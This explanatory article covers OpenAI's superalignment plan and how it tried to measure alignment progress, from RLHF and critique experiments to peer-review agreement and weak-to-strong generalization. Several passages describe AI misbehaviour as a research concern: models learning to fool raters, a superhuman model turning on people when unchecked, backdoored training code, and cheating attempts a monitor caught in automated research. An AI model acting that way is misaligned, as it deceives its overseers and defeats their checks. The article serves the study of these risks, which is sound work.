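# How OpenAI's superalignment team tried to measure progress on aligning superhuman AI

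## What did OpenAI's alignment plan need to measure?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when they cannot check its work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the word "superalignment" for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It founded a superalignment team in July 2023. The team took its central goal from a plan that the company's earlier alignment team had published in 2022. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, had a leading part in both the plan and the new team. Neither team could test a method on AI systems much smarter than people, because none existed. Leike proposed to find quantities that researchers could measure on existing models, and to improve those step by step.

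### Where human feedback runs out

The plan started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI already used on its products. Human raters compare a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then use its scores to train the original model. Raters need to judge only a sample of the outputs, because the reward model scores the rest.

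OpenAI made InstructGPT, its family of instruction-following models, by applying RLHF to models such as GPT-3. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, reports that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3 and required about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

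RLHF works only when raters can tell good work from bad. Leike, Schulman and Wu gave the example of finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, which few raters could do reliably. A model that learns from unreliable ratings may learn to tell its raters what they want to hear. Its scores could then keep rising while its work got worse.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, a rival company, explained that methods for supervising superhuman AI were hard to test because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so the methods were often unnecessary for the models available. They used an approach called sandwiching, proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable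 work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result only at the end.

In a simplified trial that used existing answer keys instead of the experts, participants answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an error-prone assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their unaided results. The trial was tiny, with five participants and 100 questions for each of the two tasks, and the researchers left out one participant per task who had done far better than the others without help.

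### The plan of August 2022

One of the three parts of OpenAI's plan was to keep improving RLHF. OpenAI considered RLHF a building block for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) but did not expect it to be enough.

Another part of the plan was to train models that help people evaluate other models. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means helping people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge alone. OpenAI put most of its effort into a version called recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants trained on human judgments help people evaluate harder tasks. For example, judging a summary of a whole book takes a long time for someone who has not read it, so OpenAI trained a model to write chapter summaries that the rater could use. The method is recursive because people also have to judge the assistant's work, and another assistant can help with that. It works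 only if each assistant's output is easier to check than the task it helps with.

The last part of the plan was to train AI systems to do alignment research. Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no alignment method that would keep working no matter how capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very hard. They aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, which OpenAI later called an automated alignment researcher. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work, which assumes that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, so they expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose one.

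In a follow-up post that December, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) described such a system as a "minimal viable product." It would not need an internet connection, lasting memory or long-term goals. It also would not need to be fully aligned, as long as people discarded whatever they could not rigorously evaluate.

The August plan came with a frank list of weaknesses:

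- It gave too little weight to robustness and to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and OpenAI was underinvesting in both.
- AI assistance in evaluation could amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning current models. After a sharp break in how AI works, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might be of no direct use.
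- The hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with building a good training signal.
- The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it were not properly aligned.

If the last of these is right, the plan fails, because people would have to solve alignment before they could get any help with it. The possibility of a sharp break matters more for measurement, because progress measured on today's models is useful only if it carries over to later ones. The authors expected fairly continuous change but gave no evidence for it.

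### Why Leike wanted a number

In the December post, Leike argued that researchers could tell whether they were making progress. Leike thought a problem becomes much more tractable once researchers have a basic system that works, even if only barely, and a proxy metric, which is something they can measure in place of a goal they can't measure directly. They can then make small changes to the system and keep the ones that improve the metric. Leike compared this to machine learning, where the model is the working system and the metric allows the next training step.

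Conceptual alignment work, which relies more on argument than on experiment, had no such metric. The best available proxy was whether other researchers thought a piece of work was progress. Leike called that "pretty flawed" because the field largely disagreed about whether any given piece was progress.

Leike did not claim to have a metric for aligning AGI. The post listed five for smaller problems on the way there.

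User preference was the most developed measure. OpenAI trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT to maximize it, and could use it to compare training methods, settings and mixtures of data. It missed some problems, such as unsafe responses, and Leike expected that models would eventually learn to fool the raters. The measure of progress on safeguards was the increase in time and effort that human or automated attackers needed to cause a failure.

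Two more metrics concerned scalable oversight. In one, researchers deliberately improve or worsen a model's answers and test whether raters notice. They can compare forms of AI assistance by measuring the raters' speed and accuracy with each, keeping the raters and the model the same. The other metric, the discriminator-critique gap, compares a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to explain them.

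The remaining metric was still a plan. OpenAI wanted to train research assistants for alignment and score them by which outputs alignment researchers preferred. This is close to the proxy that Leike had just criticized, the opinion of other researchers. Rating one output is a narrower task than judging a research program, so researchers may agree more easily, but if they cannot agree on what counts as progress, they may well disagree about the assistants' outputs too.

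### What the critique experiments found

Two of these metrics developed from an experiment that the earlier alignment team published in June 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. They then asked raters to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model.

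Raters with assistance found about 50% more flaws in the summaries. They could have been accepting bad criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues included summaries in which a human writer had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Assisted raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for those working alone. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of criticisms valid from raters with help and 73% from those without. This is decent evidence that the assistance helped. However, most of the additional flaws were minor, and people could do the task in about ten minutes anyway. The researchers warned that the result might not hold on tasks that are hard to evaluate.

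The discriminator-critique gap addresses a different worry. A model might detect that an answer is bad without being able to tell anyone why, and an assistant like that is of limited use to a rater. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write answers, to estimate whether an answer contains a flaw (the discriminator) and to write critiques. They measured the gap as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
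2. The discriminator gives each answer a probability of being flawed, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower one.
3. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer that comes off better.
4. Raters judge the quality of the answers kept in steps 2 and 3. The gap is the quality reached with the discriminator minus the quality reached with the critiques.

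One way to express quality is a win rate against an ordinary answer from the same model. Picking at random gives 0.5. With N answers to choose from, the win rate can be at most 1 − 1/(2N), so with two answers the comparison falls between 0.5 and 0.75. In an invented example, if the discriminator reached 0.65 and the critiques reached 0.60, the gap would be 0.05. A positive gap suggests that the model detects flaws that it does not state in its critiques.

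On summaries, the gap was positive and stayed roughly constant from the smallest model to the largest. On artificial tasks with known answers, it was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading test, as if the model could explain flaws better than it could detect them. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the procedure caused the negative gaps. A critique goes to a checker who knows or can work out the truth, so the model can in effect try out a guess and have it corrected. The discriminator gets no such help, so the gap depends on the checker as well as the model.

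Leike found the gap "surprisingly small" and encouraging. The team had since tried to produce a clear case of the problem in toy tasks and a purpose-built set of coding problems, without much success. But he worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew. The paper was more guarded, concluding that even large models may hold relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as critiques. It also predicted that the gap would be harder to close on realistic tasks. For example, a discriminator might recognize a summary's writer by their style and mark the summary down because that person often makes mistakes, even with no particular flaw to point to.

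Another reason to be careful with the summary result is that human judgment was the measure of quality, and the same paper had shown that unassisted raters miss most planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged this and listed the lack of ground truth, meaning correct labels to check against, as a limitation. This limitation is serious for a metric meant to help supervise systems that people cannot judge.

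Leike acknowledged in the December post that any proxy metric for alignment research can be over-optimized, producing research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He wrote that the current metrics "definitely won't be able to track progress all the way" to a full solution, but claimed they were useful for a while, until researchers needed better ones. That seems right for the assisted-rater tests, where researchers know which flaws were planted. It is harder to defend for user preference, the metric with the most data behind it, because models that learn to fool raters would score well on it.

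### The team and its deadline

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, Leike and OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever announced a new team that they would lead together. It included the earlier alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company. Its goal was more ambitious: to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. It cited "increasingly useful metrics for progress" as one reason for optimism. Later that year the team published its best-known experiment, in which weak models supervised stronger ones.

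The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and criticized the company for putting too little computing power into the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised. One of them said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure, or whether most of it might come only in the fourth year.

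Leike joined Anthropic the same month "to continue the superalignment mission," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

OpenAI has kept a version of the goal. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. The company now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the superalignment team's four years would have ended. This would be a general AI researcher, which OpenAI says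 could also work on alignment. Leike noted in 2022 that most day-to-day alignment work is ordinary machine learning research, so a system that could automate one could speed up the other. OpenAI says it cannot assume that progress on alignment will keep pace.

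## Is alignment research easier to evaluate than to produce?

Under OpenAI's plan, AI systems would write the alignment research, but people would still have to decide which of it to trust. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defended this division of labor by claiming that "evaluation is easier than generation", meaning that judging a piece of work takes less effort than producing it. If that is true of alignment research, a few people can direct many AI systems, even if the systems are somewhat worse at research than the people are.

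Recursive reward modeling also depends on the claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike expected the method to stop working at some level of difficulty, but it only had to work long enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research.

The plan needs readers who can reliably judge alignment research with much less effort than it took to produce. Anyone can read a paper faster than its author wrote it, but that doesn't make their judgment of it reliable.

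### Evidence from outside research

Leike began with formal problems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that for many problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Leike pictured an AI system that outputs mathematical proofs, which a simple program checks step by step. People would not have to trust the system, and it could speed up any alignment work they can state as formal mathematics. This is Leike's strongest case, but it covers only a small part of alignment research.

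The examples from games and shopping are weaker. Spectators can tell who is winning a soccer match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. But as Leike noted, nobody would watch a sport they couldn't follow, so popular sports are a selected sample. Phone buyers also get to use the phone, and soon find out if the battery is bad. Leike's counterexample, nutritional supplements, looks more like research. Buyers can't tell what is in a pill without expensive lab equipment, and many supplements don't do what their makers claim.

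Leike also argued that employers must be able to assess staff with much less effort than the work itself takes, because otherwise promotions and firings would be close to random. This is reasonable for most jobs, but managers can usually see how the work turned out. Evaluators can't yet do that for the alignment results that matter most, because those results concern AI systems that nobody has built.

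### How much do peer reviewers agree?

Academic research is the closest comparison. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12, about an eightieth of the effort. He also pointed to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which once sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time.

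That sounds high, but NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so two committees that decided at random would often agree too. If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers without regard to quality, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two committees each accepted 23% of papers at random, they would agree on 0.23² + 0.77², or about 65%, of their decisions. The real committees agreed on 77%, which is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. It would be 28% of the way if the committees accepted 20% of papers, and 45% if they accepted 30%.

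The committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Under the same assumption, the papers that each committee accepted and the other rejected made up about 11.5% of all submissions, or half of what each one accepted. If the second committee had chosen at random, it would have accepted only 23% of the first one's picks instead of 50%. So reviewers pick up a real but weak signal in 12 hours.

The 77% agreement rate is within the 70–80% range for OpenAI's own raters, although Leike called it "incredibly high" and much higher than theirs. It also means less than the same figure would for raters choosing between two outputs, who would agree half the time by guessing. Leike's other figure, 94% agreement on accepting papers rated for talks or spotlights, is harder to interpret. If it includes papers that neither committee rated that highly, chance could explain nearly all of it, because two committees that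 each picked 3% of papers at random would also agree 94% of the time.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since both committees may like the same fashionable topic or overlook the same mistake. Leike said only that the claim seemed true "at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS", and success at that task depends on the reviewers' opinion. An alignment method has to work on a future system, whatever reviewers thought of it. Still, Leike was right that agreement no better than chance would have counted against the plan, so the NeurIPS result should count a little in its favor.

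### Where checking is harder than making

Leike also gave exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

Critics doubt that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. The argument from P ≠ NP shows this only within the class NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside that class, checking can be harder than finding. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

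One reply is that people who commission work don't have to accept every possible program. They can ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof, and reject anything else. Leike gave a similar answer about knowledge that a model can use but can't put into words. Suppose a model writes code that relies on an intuition that a certain number is prime. An AI reviewer points out that there is no evidence for this, and people reject the code, whether or not the number is prime. This approach discards some good work. Leike thought automated alignment research could tolerate large losses of this kind, because it would not be competing with other products in a market.

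In some fields, testing an AI's work by using it would be too risky. Leike discussed a hypothetical system that predicts biology extremely well but can't explain its predictions. If it designed a drug, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and those trials could miss side effects that take years to appear.

Sending work back also requires the reviewer to notice that something is wrong. A programmer can usually confirm a security hole once someone has pointed it out. Confirming that a program has no holes is much harder, because it means ruling out every possible attack. Many claims that alignment researchers would like to make are of this harder kind, such as that a model will never deceive its users. AI critics can help by pointing out flaws, but they give less assurance that none remain. In the earlier alignment team's experiment with critiques, raters with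 AI help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

### Work that is made to pass review

Leike's most important caveat was about work designed to fool the evaluator. Go programs that play far better than any human still lose to simple tricks. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this attack would approve the training code. Running suspicious code may be unsafe, so the reviewer has to read it instead. Leike conceded that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

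This can become a problem even if the model has no intention to deceive, because training on ratings can teach it to please its raters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seemed "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not be what the user wanted.

The volume of AI research would make reviewers' mistakes matter more. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of sound papers and 10% of flawed ones. If half of the papers they receive are sound, 90% of the papers they approve are sound. But if AI systems send them 1,000 papers and only 50 are sound, the reviewers will approve 45 sound papers and 95 flawed ones. About two-thirds of the approved papers are then flawed, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

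Leike replied to such doubts that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers are in trouble too. Someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, so every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. This is a good point about the stakes, but it doesn't show that evaluation is easy. By Leike's own account, alignment researchers already disagree about whether most conceptual work is progress, so the field already has part of this problem. Human researchers also work slowly enough for others to test their results, and few of them are trying to fool anyone, whereas automated research could come out too fast to test and could be deliberately deceptive.

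### Research with a score and research without one

Alignment research varies a great deal in how easy it is to check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls research tasks "number-go-up" when they produce a score anyone can verify. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can give such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust. One example is making a model harder to jailbreak (to trick into breaking its rules). People still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a score.

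AI systems have become good at tasks that come with a score. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in which its AI model Claude worked as an alignment researcher. Claude worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and tested the result on public benchmarks. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score each method closed. A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 85 out of 100, for instance, would have closed 75% of the gap.

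Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best ones also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so it is less likely that Claude had merely learned to beat particular tests. On deception, Claude closed 85% on average, against 20% for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers, though its best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison favored Claude, because the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run.

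A monitoring model also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of them, since the model doing the research still tended to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It was less sure this would hold for future models.

Scores also help with choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing power, though the margin is uncertain (95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). But in both studies, people had decided beforehand what would count as success.

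In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment without such a score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety research and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to rate them. Four researchers rated each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

The human ratings are more relevant to OpenAI's plan, which relies on people as the final judges. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences the researcher held with strong confidence, but stayed at or below chance for the rest.

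Haste may explain some of the disagreement, since the schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the text and 9% to one not knowing relevant earlier work. More time would probably prevent many of these. It would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

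For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, a figure that applies only to such clear cases. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the choices, and the other models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

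Some of the models' errors may be fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but in a test of only 18 pairs. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could predict which proposals researchers preferred, because nobody carried out the projects to see which ones succeeded.

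### Leike's view in 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post, Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever before, but reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success. Anthropic had aimed its scalable oversight research at these tasks for a good part of 2025, and Leike did not really know why it had failed. The best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to add.

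Much of the optimism came from automated auditing, which Leike considered the best available measure of alignment, though a "very imperfect" one. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get another model to misbehave. A third model judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure over six months of 2025, and Leike thought that models' awareness of being tested explained only a small part of the improvement. People can still read what today's models write, but Leike expected that once they could no longer understand a model's actions, they would be trying to raise a score that they could not inspect and only partly believed.

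Leike classed automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, but didn't think the lack of progress had to delay it. Several areas of alignment already have usable measures, and in others researchers could write a detailed scoring guide and revise it until it was hard to cheat. The August study supports the first point, since AI agents made quick progress once they had benchmarks. Leike also suggested training models on examples of good research judgment, but experienced researchers often disagree about what good judgment is.

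Another suggestion was to let models try many things, filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication can show that a result is real, but somebody still has to decide which results are interesting. A commenter on the post also argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same one.

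Finally, Leike noted that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research, so automating everything else would still help enormously. That is probably true, but a few hours spent choosing a project can determine whether the following months of work are useful. Leike had also expected large gains from better prioritization alone in the December 2022 post, where he added that prioritization was probably the part of the work he would "least like to entrust" to models whose alignment was in doubt.

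## What did the weak-to-strong experiment measure, and what did it find?

When people can't evaluate some of a model's work, they can train it on work they can evaluate and hope that its good behavior generalizes to the rest. Leike argued against relying on generalization in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), writing that people who mainly do this are "flying blind", because without evaluation they can't tell whether it is still working. A year later, Leike co-wrote the superalignment team's first paper, which was about generalization.

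### Why the team turned to generalization

Leike's 2022 warning was about relying on a model to generalize to different or harder tasks that nobody checks. Leike accepted generalization in RLHF, because raters judge a random sample of the outputs and the rest are similar.

When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it listed this harder kind of generalization, to "tasks we can't supervise", as a research aim next to scalable oversight. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview published that month, Leike explained that the original plan had been to avoid such generalization because it was unreliable in neural networks and poorly understood. The new question was "what if we actually did understand it?" Sutskever had been raising this question a lot, and Collin Burns, a researcher on the team, was leading the work.

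Leike also thought the team could use the two approaches to check each other. It could train one model with scalable oversight and another by generalization from easier tasks, then compare their answers. If the answers differed on whether some code contained a hidden flaw, at least one model would be wrong.

Leike remained wary when the paper came out. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from December 2023, Leike wrote that using the method on tasks nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith on generalization", and was "not a fan" of taking it. A superhuman model would probably understand when people could not check its work, which would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. Leike preferred more cautious combinations:

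- Raters with AI assistance could provide the labels, and a strong reward model could generalize from those.
- People could use scalable oversight wherever it works, and generalization only where it doesn't, such as on tasks where judging the work is no easier than doing it.
- A model trained by generalization could serve only to check another model that people had trained with scalable oversight.

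On the Alignment Forum, Ansh described scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong generalization tries to get good results from a supervisor that stays weak. Ansh proposed testing both by sandwiching, withholding the correct answers until the end and letting researchers combine methods however they like.

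That test assumes the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Ansh did not see how to become confident in weak-to-strong methods for a model that behaves well on tasks people can check and badly on the others. So the two positions are only partly reconciled. Researchers can replace some of the faith with measurements on tasks whose answers they know, but they still can't tell whether the method is working on the rest.

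### The setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. For each task, they took these steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model (gave it extra training) on examples with correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labeled a second set of examples, making some mistakes.
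3. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels without showing it the correct ones.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, served as an estimate of the best that the large model could do.

They then tested all three models on new examples with known answers.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, so they were not yet chatbots. Pretraining the largest, GPT-4, took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. In the December post, Leike guessed that the team's methods needed to bridge fewer than four orders of magnitude between people and the first automated alignment researchers. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one, and the fact that evaluating work is easier than generating it might cover another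 one or two. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the rest. Leike stressed that the figures were rough, partly because models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

It wasn't obvious that the student would do better than its supervisor. Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. But a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task, so the labels may only have to show it which task to do. In a talk that week, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns described having "conflicting intuitions" about which would happen.

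### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

A small image classification experiment in the paper's appendix shows how this works. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two stronger models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, which had learned from images without labels. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each.

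| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Ceiling with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42% |

ViT-B/8 beat AlexNet by more than ResNet-50 did, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. ViT-B/8 trained on AlexNet's labels was even slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 trained on correct ones. ViT-B/8 is therefore the better choice for someone who needs an accurate classifier, while PGR measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out.

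The metric is also unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. One point of improvement gives a PGR of 50% if the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling is 82%, but about 3% if the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that PGR is invalid if the weak model beats the ceiling.

Computing PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to test the models. Researchers can use PGR to choose a method on tasks they understand, but they can't calculate it for the tasks that worried Leike.

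### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues began with the simplest method, training students to match the weak labels. The students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

The best results came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned all of them into yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student. The rise with student size is encouraging, since the method would have to work on students far more capable than their supervisors.

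Chess showed the opposite trend. The models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. With the same supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR.

On the chess task, some students with much weaker supervisors also did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. A student can have a positive PGR even if the weak labels made it worse, because PGR compares the student with its supervisor and not with what the student could do before fine-tuning.

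An audience member at Burns's talk similarly asked whether it would be better to ignore the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting alone was competitive for the very largest models but not for smaller ones. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers also tried putting a few weakly labeled examples in the prompt. For the largest students, this worked about as well as simple fine-tuning, or better. So at that size, some of the recovered gap reflects how easily the model could already do the task.

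The third task, training reward models on ChatGPT's own preference data, is the closest to alignment work. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances. The "correct" labels in this task were human preferences, so even a student with a PGR of 1 would only have matched the raters' judgment, including any mistakes.

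The researchers also tested whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones, a question Leike had described in July. In this experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, they fine-tuned models on correct labels, but only for easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, including some moderately harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

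### Three ways to recover more of the gap

The largest improvement came from a method called the auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Ordinary training penalizes the student only for differing from the weak label, while this method also rewards it for being confident in its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s)

Here *f* is the student's probability that the answer is yes, *w* is the weak supervisor's probability, and *s* is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

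The formula is equivalent to training the student toward a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student's answer therefore stays roughly the same, whereas ordinary training would pull it toward 0.3.

This helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor, because the loss also reinforces the student's confident mistakes. The results fit that explanation. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, but with the smallest supervisor and the largest student it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns said in the talk that this meant an accuracy of more than 80% for the student, compared with about 60% for the supervisor. According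 to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement of the paper, GPT-4 trained this way typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The design of the tests helped the method somewhat. Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets so that about half the answers were yes, and chose the rounding cutoff so that half the student's predictions became 1. This made little difference for most datasets but mattered a lot for a few. The method is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

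For chess, a method called bootstrapping worked better. The smallest model supervised a somewhat larger one, which labeled new puzzles for a third, larger model, which in turn labeled puzzles for the final student. This suits chess, where PGR was high when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor and low when it was much larger. Bootstrapping helped the largest students most. It is the closest of the three methods to OpenAI's broader plan, in which each generation of AI would help align the next. But in early tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

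Generative fine-tuning improved the results on reward modeling. Before giving the student any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without telling it which responses raters had preferred. This was meant to familiarize it with the material it would judge. The extra training also raised the ceiling, but PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points even when measured against the higher ceiling. PGR reached 30–40% when the researchers also stopped the training at the point where accuracy on the correct labels was highest. They called this "cheating" because it requires the correct labels.

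None of the three methods worked on every task. Most of the other methods the team tried, including several standard ways of handling noisy labels, brought little or no improvement. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as evidence that progress was possible and did not recommend using them in practice.

### How much did the team rely on the answers?

Burns and colleagues also checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, which people supervising a superhuman model could not do. Repeated checking can favor methods that happen to suit the test. To limit this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. The result of nearly 80% comes from GPT-4, on which they had not tuned the method, but the median includes some tasks they had used in development.

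Another member of Burns's audience asked how to tell whether a model is generalizing as intended when there are no correct labels. Burns called it "a really important question" without an obvious answer. One idea was to look for different ways of generalizing that fit everything people had told the model. If these led to very different predictions, people should not trust any one of them. Burns described this as mostly future work.

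The experiment is now three years old, and newer models have surpassed the 2023 version of GPT-4. But the basic finding has held up on other models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found consistent weak-to-strong generalization on 21 language datasets with an 8-billion-parameter student. Most of the changes it tried did not help, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

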